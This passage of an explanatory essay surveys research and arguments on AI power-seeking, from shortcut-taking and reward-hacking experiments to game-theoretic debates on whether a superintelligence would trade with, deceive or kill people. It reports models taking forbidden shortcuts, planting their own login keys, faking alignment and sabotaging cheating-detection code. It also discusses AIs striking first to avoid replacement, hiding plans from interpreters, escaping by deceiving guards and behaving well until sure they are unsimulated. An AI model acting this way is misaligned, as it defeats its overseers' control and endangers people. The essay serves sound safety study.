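| After pairs of answers | 29 |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 35 |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 17 |
| Final model | 9 |

More than half of the increase came before reinforcement learning began, and by the end the model produced less of this reasoning than it had at the start. In a larger version of the model, the rate also fell overall, from 36% to 22%. If optimising for correct answers steadily created a drive for power, the figures should have kept rising. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that this kind of training may instead narrow a model's reasoning to the forms that solve the problems.

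The peak is uncertain because it depended heavily on the judge. A second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the replies at step 200, compared with 88% for the final model. The tasks also measured what the model wrote, not what it would do with real tools. Still, the results count against a simple link between reinforcement learning and power-seeking, and suggest that the details of training matter more.

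*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested how ten models act when given ordinary office and computing jobs, each with an official procedure and a useful shortcut that the rules usually prohibited. In one job, a team is about to run out of cloud-computing credits. The model can scale back the team's services and request an extension, or take another team's credits without the required approval. Each model did seven jobs in eight versions, three times each, for a total of 1,680 trials across the ten models.

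The models took the shortcut in 86 trials, or about 5%. When the researchers made the official procedure impossible to complete, the rate rose from 4 in 210 to 37 in 210. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. Where the rules allowed the shortcut, models took it 7.6 percentage points less often when it did not help with the job. So the models were more likely to take the shortcut when it was useful, which is some evidence for optimisation.

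But usefulness can't explain why models behaved so differently in the same situations. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. When the official route left a team 500 credits short, GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and wrote that finance would sort it out later, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished. These differences presumably came from how developers had built or trained the models, although the experiment can't show which choices caused them.

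Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no sign that the models were planning strategically against their users. In 74 of the 83 cases that a transcript review confirmed, the model had tried the official procedure first. That is hard to reconcile with an indifferent maximiser, which would take the shortcut immediately if it were quicker and carried no penalty. However, the jobs were short and set in simulated workplaces, and a few transcripts showed that the model suspected a test.

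*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested seven models for power-seeking that their tasks didn't require. The researchers put the models in charge of a simulated Linux computer, with 2,800 tasks in total. For example, a model told to set up secure remote login might also add its own key to the administrator's account to get back in later. In some versions, the researchers warned the model that they would terminate it if it passed fewer than 70% of its tasks.

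After correcting for errors by the AI judges, Azarm and colleagues estimated power-seeking rates of between 0 and about 5% per model. The judges detected power-seeking every time the models were explicitly prompted to seek power, so the low rates are probably not due to a failure to detect it. Specification gaming and resistance to changes of goal were more pronounced. The models therefore behaved more like the racing boat than like Omohundro's chess robot, and people had chosen the tests that the models gamed.

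### From cheating to sabotage

The racing boat gamed its score but showed no wider hostility. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models that learn to cheat can also start to misbehave in other ways. The researchers told a model about ways to cheat on programming tests, then used reinforcement learning to train it on real coding tasks where the tricks worked. One trick ended the test early with a signal that falsely indicated success.

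The model learned to cheat, and it also misbehaved in ways that training had not rewarded. It pretended to share its developers' aims and cooperated with malicious requests. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the code about 12% of the time. Safety training on ordinary conversations improved its behaviour there, but some misbehaviour persisted when it worked on longer tasks with tools.

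The researchers then told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. It cheated just as readily, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. The tasks and rewards had not changed, so the pursuit of a high score can't by itself explain the sabotage. More likely, the model had learned from human writing that people who cheat tend to do other bad things, and the new instruction meant that using the tricks no longer counted as cheating.

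This is the clearest evidence in these experiments for explaining the harm by design rather than optimisation, because a small change to the training instructions removed most of it. It also supports Yudkowsky and Soares to some extent, since nobody had set out to train a model to commit sabotage. The researchers had supplied the tricks and picked tasks where they worked, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training has this effect.

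### Consistent or erratic failures

A paperclip maximiser would fail people in a consistent way, always in the direction of more paperclips. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how consistent the mistakes of real models are. They divided the error into *bias*, which is how far the average answer is from the right one, and *variance*, which is how much the answers differ from one attempt to the next:

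$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 13 has a squared bias of 9 and no variance. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has no bias and a variance of 9. Both have a mean squared error of 9, but only the first model always errs in the same direction. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*, which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

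Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, usually taking at least 30 samples per question. They also tested models on programming and safety tasks. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance between samples. Larger Qwen3 models were less erratic on easy questions but tended to be more erratic on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. Combining several attempts at the same question made the results more consistent.

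In another experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained models to imitate a program that finds the lowest point of a mathematical function step by step. As the models got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that the models learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily. The researchers argue that very few of the ways a language model could behave amount to optimising a fixed objective, so turning one into an optimiser would take considerable effort. They expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

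These results suggest that optimisation isn't the main cause of present failures, but a rise in variance's share of error doesn't mean that a model is becoming more erratic overall. If squared bias falls from 6 to 0.5 while variance falls from 3 to 1.5, variance's share of the error rises from 33% to 75% even though both have fallen. Hägele and colleagues also chose tasks where they thought the training objective matched what people wanted. They warn that where the objective is wrong, bias could come to dominate as models improve. The boat in CoastRunners is an example, since a better player would have circled the lagoon more reliably.

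In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a security test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated why and reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. Optimisation for a score explains this behaviour better than random error does, but the agents had a score to pursue because people had set the test. The behaviour does not suggest that they valued power for its own sake.

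### How models treat weaker players

Other experiments use economic games to test whether models' choices give any weight to other players' payoffs. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the split. A player that cared only about its own money would give nothing, since the recipient can't retaliate.

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) compared four models with versions that reason at length before answering. They ran each game 100 times per model.

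| Model family | Average share given away, ordinary model | Average share given away, reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o and o1) | 49.6% | 42.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.3% | 29.7% |
| DeepSeek (V3 and R1) | 48.8% | 27.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.0% | 32.1% |

The reasoning models gave less in every model family, but all of them gave away more than a quarter on average. A system that cared only about maximising its own money would not do that. Their training had left them with some concern for others, or at least with the habit of acting as people do in such games.

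In a public goods game, four players each decide whether to pay into a fund, which doubles the money and divides it equally. A player gets back only 50 cents for each dollar they pay in, so a selfish player pays nothing, but everyone does better if all four pay. GPT-4o cooperated in 96 of 100 games and o1 in only 20. In ten-round games, all-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, compared with 740 for all-o1 groups.

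GPT-4o cooperated in only 33% of games when researchers had it reason in 15 steps. This is the best evidence for the view that reasoning makes machines selfish, because the model was the same and only the amount of reasoning changed. But in one trial with five steps, GPT-4o's list of steps ended by telling it to "ensure self-interest", an aim that the arithmetic of the game doesn't require. Something other than reasoning had to make the model's own payoff the goal, though reasoning may have made the model better at pursuing it.

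Claude cooperated in 93 of 100 public goods games even when it reasoned at length, while DeepSeek-V3, without explicit reasoning, cooperated in only 23. If reasoning alone led to selfishness, Claude should have cooperated less than DeepSeek-V3. The differences between companies' models again suggest that training matters at least as much as reasoning.

Stronger models can also use their skill against weaker ones. In a bargaining game in *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged a payoff of 83.35 as the proposer against GPT-4.1 mini, which left the weaker model at a clear disadvantage. Bargaining skill helps explain how Gemini got so much, but not why it tried to get more than an equal share.

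Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, gave one player power over the others. Four copies of the same model shared a pool of $120 and could take money from it in each of 12 rounds. Whatever they left doubled, up to the original $120, but the pool collapsed if they left less than $12. In one version, a "king" moved last, after seeing what the other three had taken, and could take everything that remained.

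Of the six models Borah reports on in detail, five kept the pool going for the full 12 rounds in every run when all the players were equal. With a king, only GPT-4o did. GPT-5's pools lasted 3.8 rounds on average, and the king in GPT-4o-mini's games took 96% of what the others had left. When the king could also lie to the others about the size of the pool, the six models' survival rate was on average 87% lower than in the game among equals.

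Most of these kings were bad at maximising their own points, even though they look like ruthless maximisers. Each player gets one point for every $3 it takes, plus a quarter of a point for every dollar that remains. Suppose the three weaker players take $15 each, leaving $75. A king who takes it all gets 25 points and ends the game. A king who takes only $15 gets 20 points that round and leaves $60, which then doubles to $120. A king who does this for 11 rounds and takes everything in the twelfth gets 245 points in total.

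A competent selfish king would therefore look after the pool until the last round, as Moldbug's Fnargl looked after his subjects. In the surviving runs that Borah illustrates, with GPT-4o and o3, the kings took very little at first and a large share only at the end. Either concern for the others or good selfish planning could explain the early restraint, though taking so much in the last round looks more like planning. Optimisation is a poor explanation for the runs where the pool collapsed early, because the king lost points too.

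The rules of the game also made a large difference. Borah tested a "boss" who moved last, like the king, but could take no more than $30 a round. With GPT-5 in every role, the pool survived all five runs under a boss and none of the five under a king. The model was the same in both cases, so neither its training nor its ability to reason can explain the difference. Five runs of each is a small sample, but the $30 limit seems to have protected the weaker players without any change to the model's values.

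## 2008 to 2026: whether it would cooperate or trade with weaker agents

The limit on what Borah's boss could take protected the weaker players because the rules of the game enforced it. In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry* into morals (1751), Hume considered a case without such enforcement. He imagined rational creatures living among people but so weak in body and mind that they could never resist, or make anyone feel the effects of their resentment. He thought the laws of humanity would oblige people to treat these creatures gently, but people would not be bound by justice in dealing with them, and the creatures could own nothing: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions".

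Hume reached this conclusion because he thought usefulness was the only reason justice exists. Property rules help people live together when they could hurt one another and gain from one another's work. Someone who can take whatever he wants at no risk gets nothing from such rules. Hume also thought property would be pointless if nature gave everyone more than they could want. Abundance can't bring peace with a paperclip maker, because a paperclip maker can always use more steel.

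Zagorac, in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable* (2015), calls the passage controversial and counts rough equality of power among Hume's conditions for justice. *Hume on Resentment* points out that the creatures are rational enough to obey orders, hand over their possessions and resent their position. Hume seems to assume that the rules of justice exclude the creatures because they had no part in making those rules. That doesn't follow, since the law protects infants, who had no part in making it, although infants have adults who care about them.

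Hume thought that people stand in this position towards animals. He also wrote that Europeans' superiority over the peoples of the Americas had tempted them to imagine that they were in the same position there, and to throw off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". The colonists had ordinary human sympathies, so great power can be disastrous for the weak even when nobody is maximising anything. An indifferent machine would be worse in one respect. It would lack the compassion that was the creatures' only protection, so people would need some way to hurt it or something to offer it.

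### A dilemma with lives on one side and paperclips on the other

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of two agents who would both gain from cooperating but each have a reason not to. Two accomplices, held separately, each face a year in prison. Testifying takes a year off a prisoner's own sentence and adds two years to the other's. Each does better by testifying, whatever the other does, but if both testify, they each serve two years instead of the one they would have served by staying silent.

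Yudkowsky (2008), in *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, objected that this story doesn't give human readers a real dilemma, because they have to pretend to be entirely selfish, and most people care at least a little if an accomplice spends three years in prison. A commenter who teaches game theory replied that the payoffs are supposed to cover everything a player cares about, including what happens to the other player, but admitted that students mostly miss this. Another commenter worked out that if both players cared about each other's payoffs as much as their own, there would be no dilemma.

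So Yudkowsky replaced the accomplice with a paperclip maximiser from another dimension. Four billion people have a fatal disease that only a substance called S can cure. People can produce S only by working with the machine, which can use S to make paperclips. Just before the connection between the dimensions collapses, each side has one chance to seize extra S, but seizing it destroys some.

| | Machine cooperates | Machine defects |
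|---|---|---|
| **Humans cooperate** | 2 billion lives, 2 paperclips | 0 lives, 3 paperclips |
| **Humans defect** | 3 billion lives, 0 paperclips | 1 billion lives, 1 paperclip |

Each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does. People save another billion lives, and the machine gets one more paperclip. But if both defect, the result is a billion lives and one paperclip, when it would have been two billion lives and two paperclips if both had cooperated.

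Yudkowsky chose these numbers to make readers indignant at having to weigh a billion lives against a couple of paperclips. Most readers would gladly take all of S if they could. They care as little about the machine's paperclips as the machine does about their lives, so a mind can want to defect here without being defective or inhuman.

The usual reasons for cooperating are missing from this game. The two sides have no past or future dealings with each other, and no court can punish either of them. People can't offer to make paperclips in the machine's universe or threaten to destroy any there. Adding these reasons back one at a time shows how much each would help.

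*Repetition.* Suppose the two sides play many rounds, and after each round there is a probability $\delta$ of another. People cooperate until the machine defects, and then defect forever. If the machine always cooperates, it expects $2/(1-\delta)$ paperclips in total. If it defects immediately and from then on, it expects 3 in the first round and 1 in every later round:

$$3 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}$$

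Cooperating is better when $\delta$ is above 1/2. But if both sides know which round is last, neither has a reason to cooperate in it. Nothing they do in the round before can change that, so they have no reason to cooperate in that round either, and so on back to the first.

*Enforcement.* If a court takes two paperclips from the machine each time it defects, defecting earns it 1 paperclip instead of 3 when people cooperate, and −1 instead of 1 when they don't. The machine then does better by cooperating, whether or not people cooperate.

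Suppose the two sides reason so similarly that there is an 80% chance they make the same choice. A machine that cooperates can expect 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 paperclips, and one that defects can expect 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff whenever the chance of a match is above 75%. Philosophers disagree about whether this calculation is legitimate. Under causal decision theory, which judges an act only by what it causes, the machine should defect, because its choice has no effect on what people do. Yudkowsky didn't say in the essay what he would do, but when a commenter favored defecting, he replied that he had never said he would defect.

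All three remedies assume that people can affect how many paperclips the machine gets. In Yudkowsky's game they can, because they can seize some of S. If they were too weak to do that, the machine would get two paperclips by sharing and three by taking, however many rounds it played, so it would face no dilemma. One commenter compared the game to the Spanish conquest of Mesoamerica, where some inhabitants are said to have asked whether the Spaniards ate gold. Where the conquerors could simply take the gold, the situation was closer to the one Hume described.

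### Hot dogs and buns

People who can't threaten a machine might still be able to trade with it. The economist David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky explains the law with two imaginary countries in the MIRI essay discussed earlier, where he doubts that machines with limited goals would last.

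| | Hours to make 10 hot dogs | Hours to make 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 |

Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia needs 18 hours for the hot dogs and 8 for the buns, or 26 in total, while Sylvania needs 30 and 20, or 50 in total.

Now suppose Freedonia gives Sylvania 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs, which takes 16 + 9 = 25 hours. Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs and no buns, which takes 45 hours. Both countries have the same food as before, but Freedonia has saved an hour and Sylvania has saved five.

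Trade helps because the two countries give up different numbers of buns to make a hot dog. In the time each takes to make one hot dog, Freedonia could make 2.25 buns and Sylvania could make 1.5. Both gain at any price between 1.5 and 2.25 buns per hot dog, and here the price is 2. If Freedonia became a thousand times faster at making both foods, this range would stay the same, and Freedonia would still save some time by trading. People sometimes conclude from this that a superintelligent machine would always find it worthwhile to trade with humans.

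### When taking pays better than trading

The hot dog example assumes that Sylvania will continue to exist with its workers and land. It compares trading with Sylvania only to leaving it alone, and not to conquering it, which might benefit Freedonia more. Yudkowsky points out that the law doesn't guarantee that Europeans would gain more from trading with Native Americans than from taking their land, since the land could be worth more to the Europeans than the trade.

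In the notation introduced earlier, an indifferent maximiser takes instead of trading when what people hold is worth more to it than a deal plus the cost of using force:

$$R > T + C$$

Suppose people live in a valley with enough iron for 50 million paperclips. The machine would gain 10 million paperclips by trading with them over the whole period it cares about. If it fought them, it would lose 20 million but gain the valley's 50 million, for a net gain of 30 million, so it would take the valley. If the people could fortify the valley so that the machine would lose 45 million by fighting, its net gain would fall to 5 million and it would trade. If it later invented weapons that cut the loss to 5 million, its net gain from fighting would be 45 million, and it would take the valley even if the gain from trade had doubled to 20 million.

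Comparative advantage guarantees only that the gain $T$ can be above zero, however small, and it doesn't account for $R$ or $C$. It is therefore a poor argument for safety, although it is a good argument for trade between countries that can't or won't conquer each other.

The law also doesn't guarantee that trade will keep the weaker party alive. Yudkowsky's example is horses. After people had cars, horses could still pull carts, but their work was often no longer worth the hay they ate, and some went to glue factories. Something similar could happen to people, whose bodies run on about 100 watts. Suppose, again as an invented case, that a machine could use 100 watts to do the work of ten people. It would give no more than 10 watts in exchange for one person's work, too little to keep that person alive. People could live on that wage only if they also owned land, sunlight or savings, which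 the machine might take.

The machine must also be unable to get the same thing for less. Someone who would get $77 worth of enjoyment from a biscuit still won't pay $77 for it if a shop sells the same biscuit for a dollar. Similarly, even if a machine badly wanted human advice, it would offer little in return if it could use few resources to build a program that gave equally good advice.

### Contracts for machines

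These calculations depend partly on the law, which penalizes some acts and lets people rely on each other's promises. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that governments could make conflict less likely by giving advanced AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. The argument requires only that the AIs have goals that conflict with human goals, reason strategically, and have some chance of defeating humanity but no certainty of it. It does not assume that they are conscious or deserve these rights.

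At present, an AI is the property of the company that made it. If its goals overlap with the company's by only 40%, the company will want to replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%, and the law will support the company. An AI that foresees this has a reason to attack first. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which "attack" means trying to disempower the other side permanently. The AI's payoff comes first in each pair.

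| | Humans attack | Humans leave it alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI leaves them alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down and has nothing more to lose.

A right not to be shut down might keep the peace but, oddly, only while people continued to exploit the AI. Suppose people keep the AI working mostly for them but treat it a little better, so that it gets 1,500 if it obeys and they get 3,500. The AI would rather obey than fight for 1,000, and people would rather use it than leave it alone and get 3,000. But if they became kinder and left it alone, the AI could get 5,000 by attacking them.

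It is also fragile. If a surprise attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the two sides would still be in a prisoner's dilemma, but no right of this kind could resolve it. The AI would need more than 1,000 to obey and people would need more than 3,000 to go on using it, but there would be only 3,999 to divide. The AI would also have little reason to trust people to honor the right. Every improvement in its treatment leaves people with less, so they are always tempted to withdraw it. If they expect the AI to become stronger, they also have a reason to attack while they still can.

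Salib and Goldstein think contracts avoid these problems because both sides gain from them. Without courts, selling something is a prisoner's dilemma. If the buyer and seller both keep their word, each gets 3, but either could get 5 by cheating the other, so they don't trade and each gets 1. A court that makes cheats pay damages reduces the 5 to 2, so both sides do best by keeping their word.

Courts can enforce small bargains between an AI and people, but they might not be able to enforce a contract between an AI and a government not to destroy each other. If one side broke it, there might be no court left, or nobody left to bring a case. An AI needs computing power for almost any goal, and people own the computers, so someone could offer it computing time, to use as it liked, in return for designing a vaccine. Over many years, billions of such deals might be worth far more than either side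 could get by fighting. An AI with property would also have something to lose, so fines and other penalties would begin to deter it. Corporations can already make contracts and own property, even though their goals often conflict with other people's.

As a rough guide, the payoffs in the table imply that trade would have to add more than 2,000 to each side's peaceful payoff of 3,000 to make peace worth more than a surprise attack. Even then, if trade added value only while both sides were peaceful, a side that expected an attack would still do better by attacking, since it would get 1,000 instead of 0. War would therefore be stable, as would peace once each side trusted the other. Salib and Goldstein make the stronger claim that the gains from repeated trade could make cooperation the best strategy whatever the other side does.

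A powerful AI has more reason to trade with people if it needs them for the gains to continue. Suppose an AI that trades controls half the world's resources, which grow by 5% a year, partly because of human work. If it attacks and wins, the fighting destroys a fifth of all resources, and the AI controls the remaining 80%, which grows by only 4% a year. With these invented figures, the AI that attacked has more at first, but the AI that traded has more after about 50 years, so a patient AI could prefer to trade. If machines could replace human workers and keep growth at 5%, the AI that attacked would stay ahead forever.

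Salib and Goldstein expect people to remain useful for longer than many commentators think, partly because of comparative advantage. They accept that an AI strong enough to be sure of winning might need nothing from people and face no risk in attacking them. Their proposal may therefore work best while AIs are strong enough to be dangerous but still need people. That period could still be valuable, because people could use it to learn how to build safer machines. The rights would change which actions were profitable for an AI without changing what it wanted, so it could go back to taking things by force if that became profitable again.

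### Paying a machine not to gamble

People could also pay an AI for things other than work, such as admitting that its goals differ from theirs or not trying to escape. A small payment might be enough if the AI had little chance of escaping, but the amount needed would depend on the shape of its utility function.

Suppose a machine has a one in 1,000 chance of seizing control and making $10^{20}$ paperclips, and will make none if it fails. People offer it a fixed number of paperclips to give up the attempt. If it simply maximises the expected number of paperclips, the attempt is worth $10^{17}$ paperclips, so any smaller offer fails. If its utility is the logarithm of one plus the number of paperclips, success has a utility of about 46, and a one in 1,000 chance of it is worth about 0.046. One paperclip has a utility of about 0.69, so an offer of one would be enough.

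Neither machine cares about people, but the second, like the logarithmic paperclip maker described earlier, is reluctant to gamble. An agent with many goals that it can satisfy would probably also want little in return for cooperating, provided people could give it what it wanted. The paperclip maker in the usual example is nearly the worst possible partner for this kind of deal.

The payment would also have to depend on something people could check. A machine might take the paperclips and try to escape anyway, or invent a conflict of goals to collect a reward for admitting it. It would also doubt whether people would pay. Giving it the right to enforce contracts would help with that doubt but do little to prevent cheating, because a machine that had taken over the courts could ignore its side of the bargain.

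### Keeping a promise after winning

Some people hope that a sufficiently rational machine would keep its promises to humans even when humans could no longer enforce them. This hope comes from decision theories designed for cases like Newcomb's problem, in which a player can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the player to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty.

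If the predictor is right with probability $p$, a player who takes only the closed box can expect $p$ × $1 million, and a player who takes both can expect $(1-p)$ × $1 million plus $1,000. Taking one box is better by this calculation if $p$ is above 0.5005. Defenders of causal decision theory would take both boxes anyway, because the choice can't change whether the money is already there. Some newer theories recommend taking one box because they treat the prediction as depending on the same reasoning as the choice.

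These theories recommend cooperation only when the other side's behaviour depends on whether the agent would cooperate. If the predictor filled the closed box regardless of what it expected, they would recommend taking both boxes. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma against someone certain to cooperate, they would normally recommend defecting.

Suppose people have locked up a paperclip maximiser, and it offers them half the universe if they let it out. Once free, it could make twice as many paperclips by breaking its promise. If it follows causal decision theory, it will break the promise, because keeping it can't affect a release that has already happened. If it follows one of the newer theories, it should consider whether people would have released it if it had been the kind of machine that breaks its promises.

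Let $k$ be the probability that people release a machine that would keep its word, and $b$ the probability that they release one that wouldn't. A trustworthy machine can expect $k/2$ of the universe and a treacherous one $b$, so the machine has a reason to be trustworthy only if $k > 2b$. If people release 60% of trustworthy machines and 20% of treacherous ones, a trustworthy machine can expect 30% of the universe and a treacherous one 20%. If people release 40% of treacherous machines instead, a treacherous machine can expect 40%, so the machine should betray the people who release it.

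People who only guess whether the machine will keep its word give it no reason to be honest. They might look at its code, decide that there is a 50% chance it will keep its word, and release it because an expected quarter of the universe seems better than whatever the next machine would offer. But they would also have released a treacherous machine that looked the same, so $k$ and $b$ are equal. Once released, the machine could see that they had been guessing and keep everything.

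To make $k$ much larger than $b$, people would have to understand how the machine will make decisions long after it has become far more intelligent than they are. Nobody can fully interpret the weights of a modern AI system. A machine that wanted a deal would have a reason to make itself easy to understand, as in Miller and colleagues' example of a machine that rewrites its goals to win Alice's trust. It would have an even stronger reason to seem easy to understand while hiding a plan to cheat. It might hide the plan in a part of itself that other powerful machines could understand but people could not, which would let it cheat people while keeping its word to those machines.

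If people could reliably tell honest machines from dishonest ones, they might know enough about minds to build a machine that shared their values, and would not need the deal. That seems likely but not certain, since checking one promise could be easier than designing a good mind. However, they would have to check that nothing else in the machine could override the promise, and that the machine understood what they wanted their half of the universe to contain. The second check brings back the problem of describing complex human values.

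The deal would face other difficulties even if people could check it. If a second company were about to release its own AI, the first machine might get a better bargain from that AI than from people. A very capable machine might also escape by deceiving its guards or finding a flaw in its prison. Because it would have freed itself, neither kind of decision theory would give it a reason to reward anyone.

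### Rewards in a simulation

Another proposal tries to avoid having to read the machine's mind. In some possible futures, people may build a safe AI and survive. They could then simulate the kinds of machine that might have killed them, and reward any that spared the simulated people by making some real paperclips. A real machine that couldn't tell whether it was in one of these simulations might spare people in case it was.

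Asking for half the universe wouldn't work. If people got half and promised to spend 1% of the universe on paperclips, the machine would end up with 51% by sparing them and 100% by taking everything. People could ask for much less. Suppose the machine thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance that it is in such a simulation, and that the reward for sparing people would be a thousandth of a universe. The expected reward is then a millionth of a universe, so sparing people is worthwhile if the machine gives up less than about that much by doing so. The proposal therefore depends on how much the machine would give up by sparing people, and on how likely it thinks anyone is to reward it.

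The machine might be able to tell that it is in the real world. A simulation has less computing power than the universe that contains it, so the machine could try a problem that takes an enormous amount of computing, such as factoring certain very large numbers, and see whether it succeeds. It could also make unusual trades on a stock market and check whether the market responded as one full of real people would. Simulators with plenty of resources might fake some of these results. But the machine could treat people well until it was confident that its world was real, and then take what they had.

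Another objection is that simulators could reward anything, including making paperclips or filling the universe with corkscrews. If each possibility were as likely as its opposite, they would cancel out. A defender can reply that they aren't equally likely, because the machine has met people, who have an obvious interest in being spared, but has no evidence of anyone who would reward corkscrews. This seems reasonable, but it supports only a small difference in probability, and simulators would have many other uses for the same resources.

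Punishing the simulated machines would probably work less well than rewarding them. An agent that gives in to threats gives others a reason to threaten it, so a machine that expected to meet many other agents might do best by ignoring threats as a policy. If people carried out the punishment anyway, they would be using resources to follow through on a threat that had already failed to protect them.

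A paperclip maker might have a commercial reason to preserve people without giving them any resources. It could scan their brains before killing them and store the scans, in case it later met aliens who would trade paperclips for them. The aliens might then give the scanned people somewhere to live. The machine would have traded with the aliens and not with people, whose survival would depend on the aliens' compassion.

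## 2023 to 2026: whether it would spare people when the cost is tiny

If people have nothing to offer a machine and no way to punish it, their survival depends on how much it would have to give up to spare them and on whether it cares about them at all. Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, made the pessimistic case in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He asked why an AI that was truly indifferent to people would kill them instead of ignoring them.

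Soares's first reason is energy. He recalled that burning the living matter on a square metre of the earth yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area, though he had not checked the calculation for years. An AI could use that energy to think and build faster. Distant galaxies are gradually moving out of reach as the universe expands, so an AI that starts sooner can reach more of them.

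If Soares's figure is about right, everything alive on earth holds roughly as much energy as the sun gives off in less than a thousandth of a second. But an indifferent AI can use both. It will burn the forests as long as they yield more energy than collecting them takes. It will also use the sun, perhaps by building a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors that captures nearly all of a star's light. The earth would then freeze, and everyone would die even if the AI never touched them.

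Soares's other reason is the risk of people building a rival AI. He thought the first AI would find it easier to kill people than to watch them closely enough to stop them from trying.

Soares limited this argument to AIs that are completely indifferent to people. He told commenters more than once that the post did not try to show that an AI *would* be indifferent, which he argued elsewhere. He also wrote that making an AI care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as giving it the right goals.

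### A billionth or a trillionth

Paul Christiano replied that the argument needed numbers. He guessed that killing people would increase an AI's resources by only about one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. Most of that gain would come from expanding sooner, because keeping the earth livable might slow the AI's expansion by something more like a month than a year. That delay is very small compared with the billions of years it could use the galaxies it reached. He considered the energy in living things negligible even next to that delay. He also thought a powerful AI could be almost perfectly safe from people while using much less than a trillionth of its resources to guard against them.

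If the gain is that small, even a slight preference for or against people will outweigh it. An AI that slightly preferred people dead would kill them whether or not it needed their atoms. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Christiano pointed out that people would spend far more than that on things like treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

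Christiano's reply does not cover an AI with no preference at all about people, because such an AI would take the extra billionth. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, shares many of Christiano's views and explicitly accepts this point. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), he writes that everyone would die if AIs had effectively all the power, did not care about people and had no outside incentive to spare them. Both sides therefore agree that a powerful AI would kill people if it were completely indifferent to them, but they disagree about whether it would be completely indifferent.

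### Seventy-seven dollars' worth of sunlight

In the 2024 MIRI essay discussed earlier, Yudkowsky answered people who thought an AI would leave the earth alone because the solar system is so big. The earth covers about $4.5 \times 10^{-10}$ of the sky as seen from the sun, so an AI that left a hole in its Dyson sphere to let sunlight reach the earth would lose about that fraction of its energy.

The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77. Yudkowsky argues that Arnault won't give someone $77 just because he can easily afford to. He could spend it on an expensive biscuit, but whether he does depends much more on whether he wants one than on how rich he is. Even if he spent his money carelessly, $77 at a time, it would run out after about 2.2 billion purchases, and there are many more things than that he could buy.

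We can calculate how much an AI would have to want people to survive. Suppose it gives a weight of $w$ to human survival and $1-w$ to using resources for its main goal, and sparing people costs a fraction $c$ of those resources. If it spares them, its utility is $(1-w)(1-c) + w$. If it doesn't, its utility is $1-w$. So it spares them when

$$\frac{w}{1-w} > c$$

For the sunlight, $c$ is $4.5 \times 10^{-10}$, so $w$ must exceed about one part in 2.2 billion. With Christiano's lowest figure for $c$, a $w$ of one part in a trillion would be enough.

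People may need less energy than even the sunlight supplies. Yudkowsky notes that eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, which is roughly $2 \times 10^{-15}$ of the sun's output. In *To a powerful AI, wouldn’t preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares say that a superintelligence would not spare even that much unless it cared about the result. This is the same condition with a smaller $c$. The required weight approaches zero as $c$ shrinks, but an AI with a weight of exactly zero would not spare people however small $c$ became.

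Slight concern protects people if it is concern for their survival, but it may not if it is only a slight liking for every resource they hold. The agent in this calculation values people's survival as a single outcome, which it can get in full by giving up almost nothing. The agent in the earlier model also gave the human region a small weight, but it valued each bit there separately. It burned every bit it could use because each was worth more to it in a factory.

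It also matters whether the AI's concern for people grows with its wealth. A commenter on Greenblatt's post imagined an AI that loses 1 unit of utility for each person it kills, gains 1,000 from using a star for its own purposes, and gains 10 from giving a star to people. It would never give people a star. But killing eight billion people would reduce its utility as much as losing eight million stars, so it would leave the solar system alone rather than kill them.

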